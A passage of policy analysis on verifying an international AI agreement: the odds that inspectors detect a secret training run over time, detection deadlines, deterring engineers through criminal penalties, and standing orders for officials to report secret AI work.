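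The chance of detection also depends on how long inspections continue. If inspectors had a 20% chance of finding a hidden laboratory each year, they would have a 67% chance of finding it within five years, provided that each year's search was independent. The searches may not be independent, because a laboratory that fools inspectors once may fool them again in the same way. The Soviet organisation Biopreparat fooled outsiders for years.

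Inspectors may not have five years to find a secret AI project. Parshall aims to find a secret training run within two years because, under an agreement that slowed AI progress, a later run with better chips and methods would overtake any run that took longer. Without such an agreement, he puts the limit at about four and a half months. A publication requirement would not by itself slow progress, so inspectors might find a project only after it had finished. The penalty could then come too late to matter, as Shulman and Armstrong warned.

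The people a secret project needs may be easier to deter than the government that orders it. An engineer gains far less from a successful project than the state does, and might face prison for taking part. Scher estimates that making frontier research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of the previous level, but calls this figure speculative. Deterrence would also depend on prosecutors being willing to act, which is doubtful if their own government is behind the project.

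National leaders could make secret work riskier by telling officials in advance to report it, even if a superior ordered the work. Scher cites as a precedent a 1973 instruction from CIA director James Schlesinger telling all employees to report activities outside the agency's legal role. A similar order on AI would take few resources and reveal no technical secrets. Foreign governments would have more reason to believe the order if employees could also report to someone outside the ministry and the law protected those who did.
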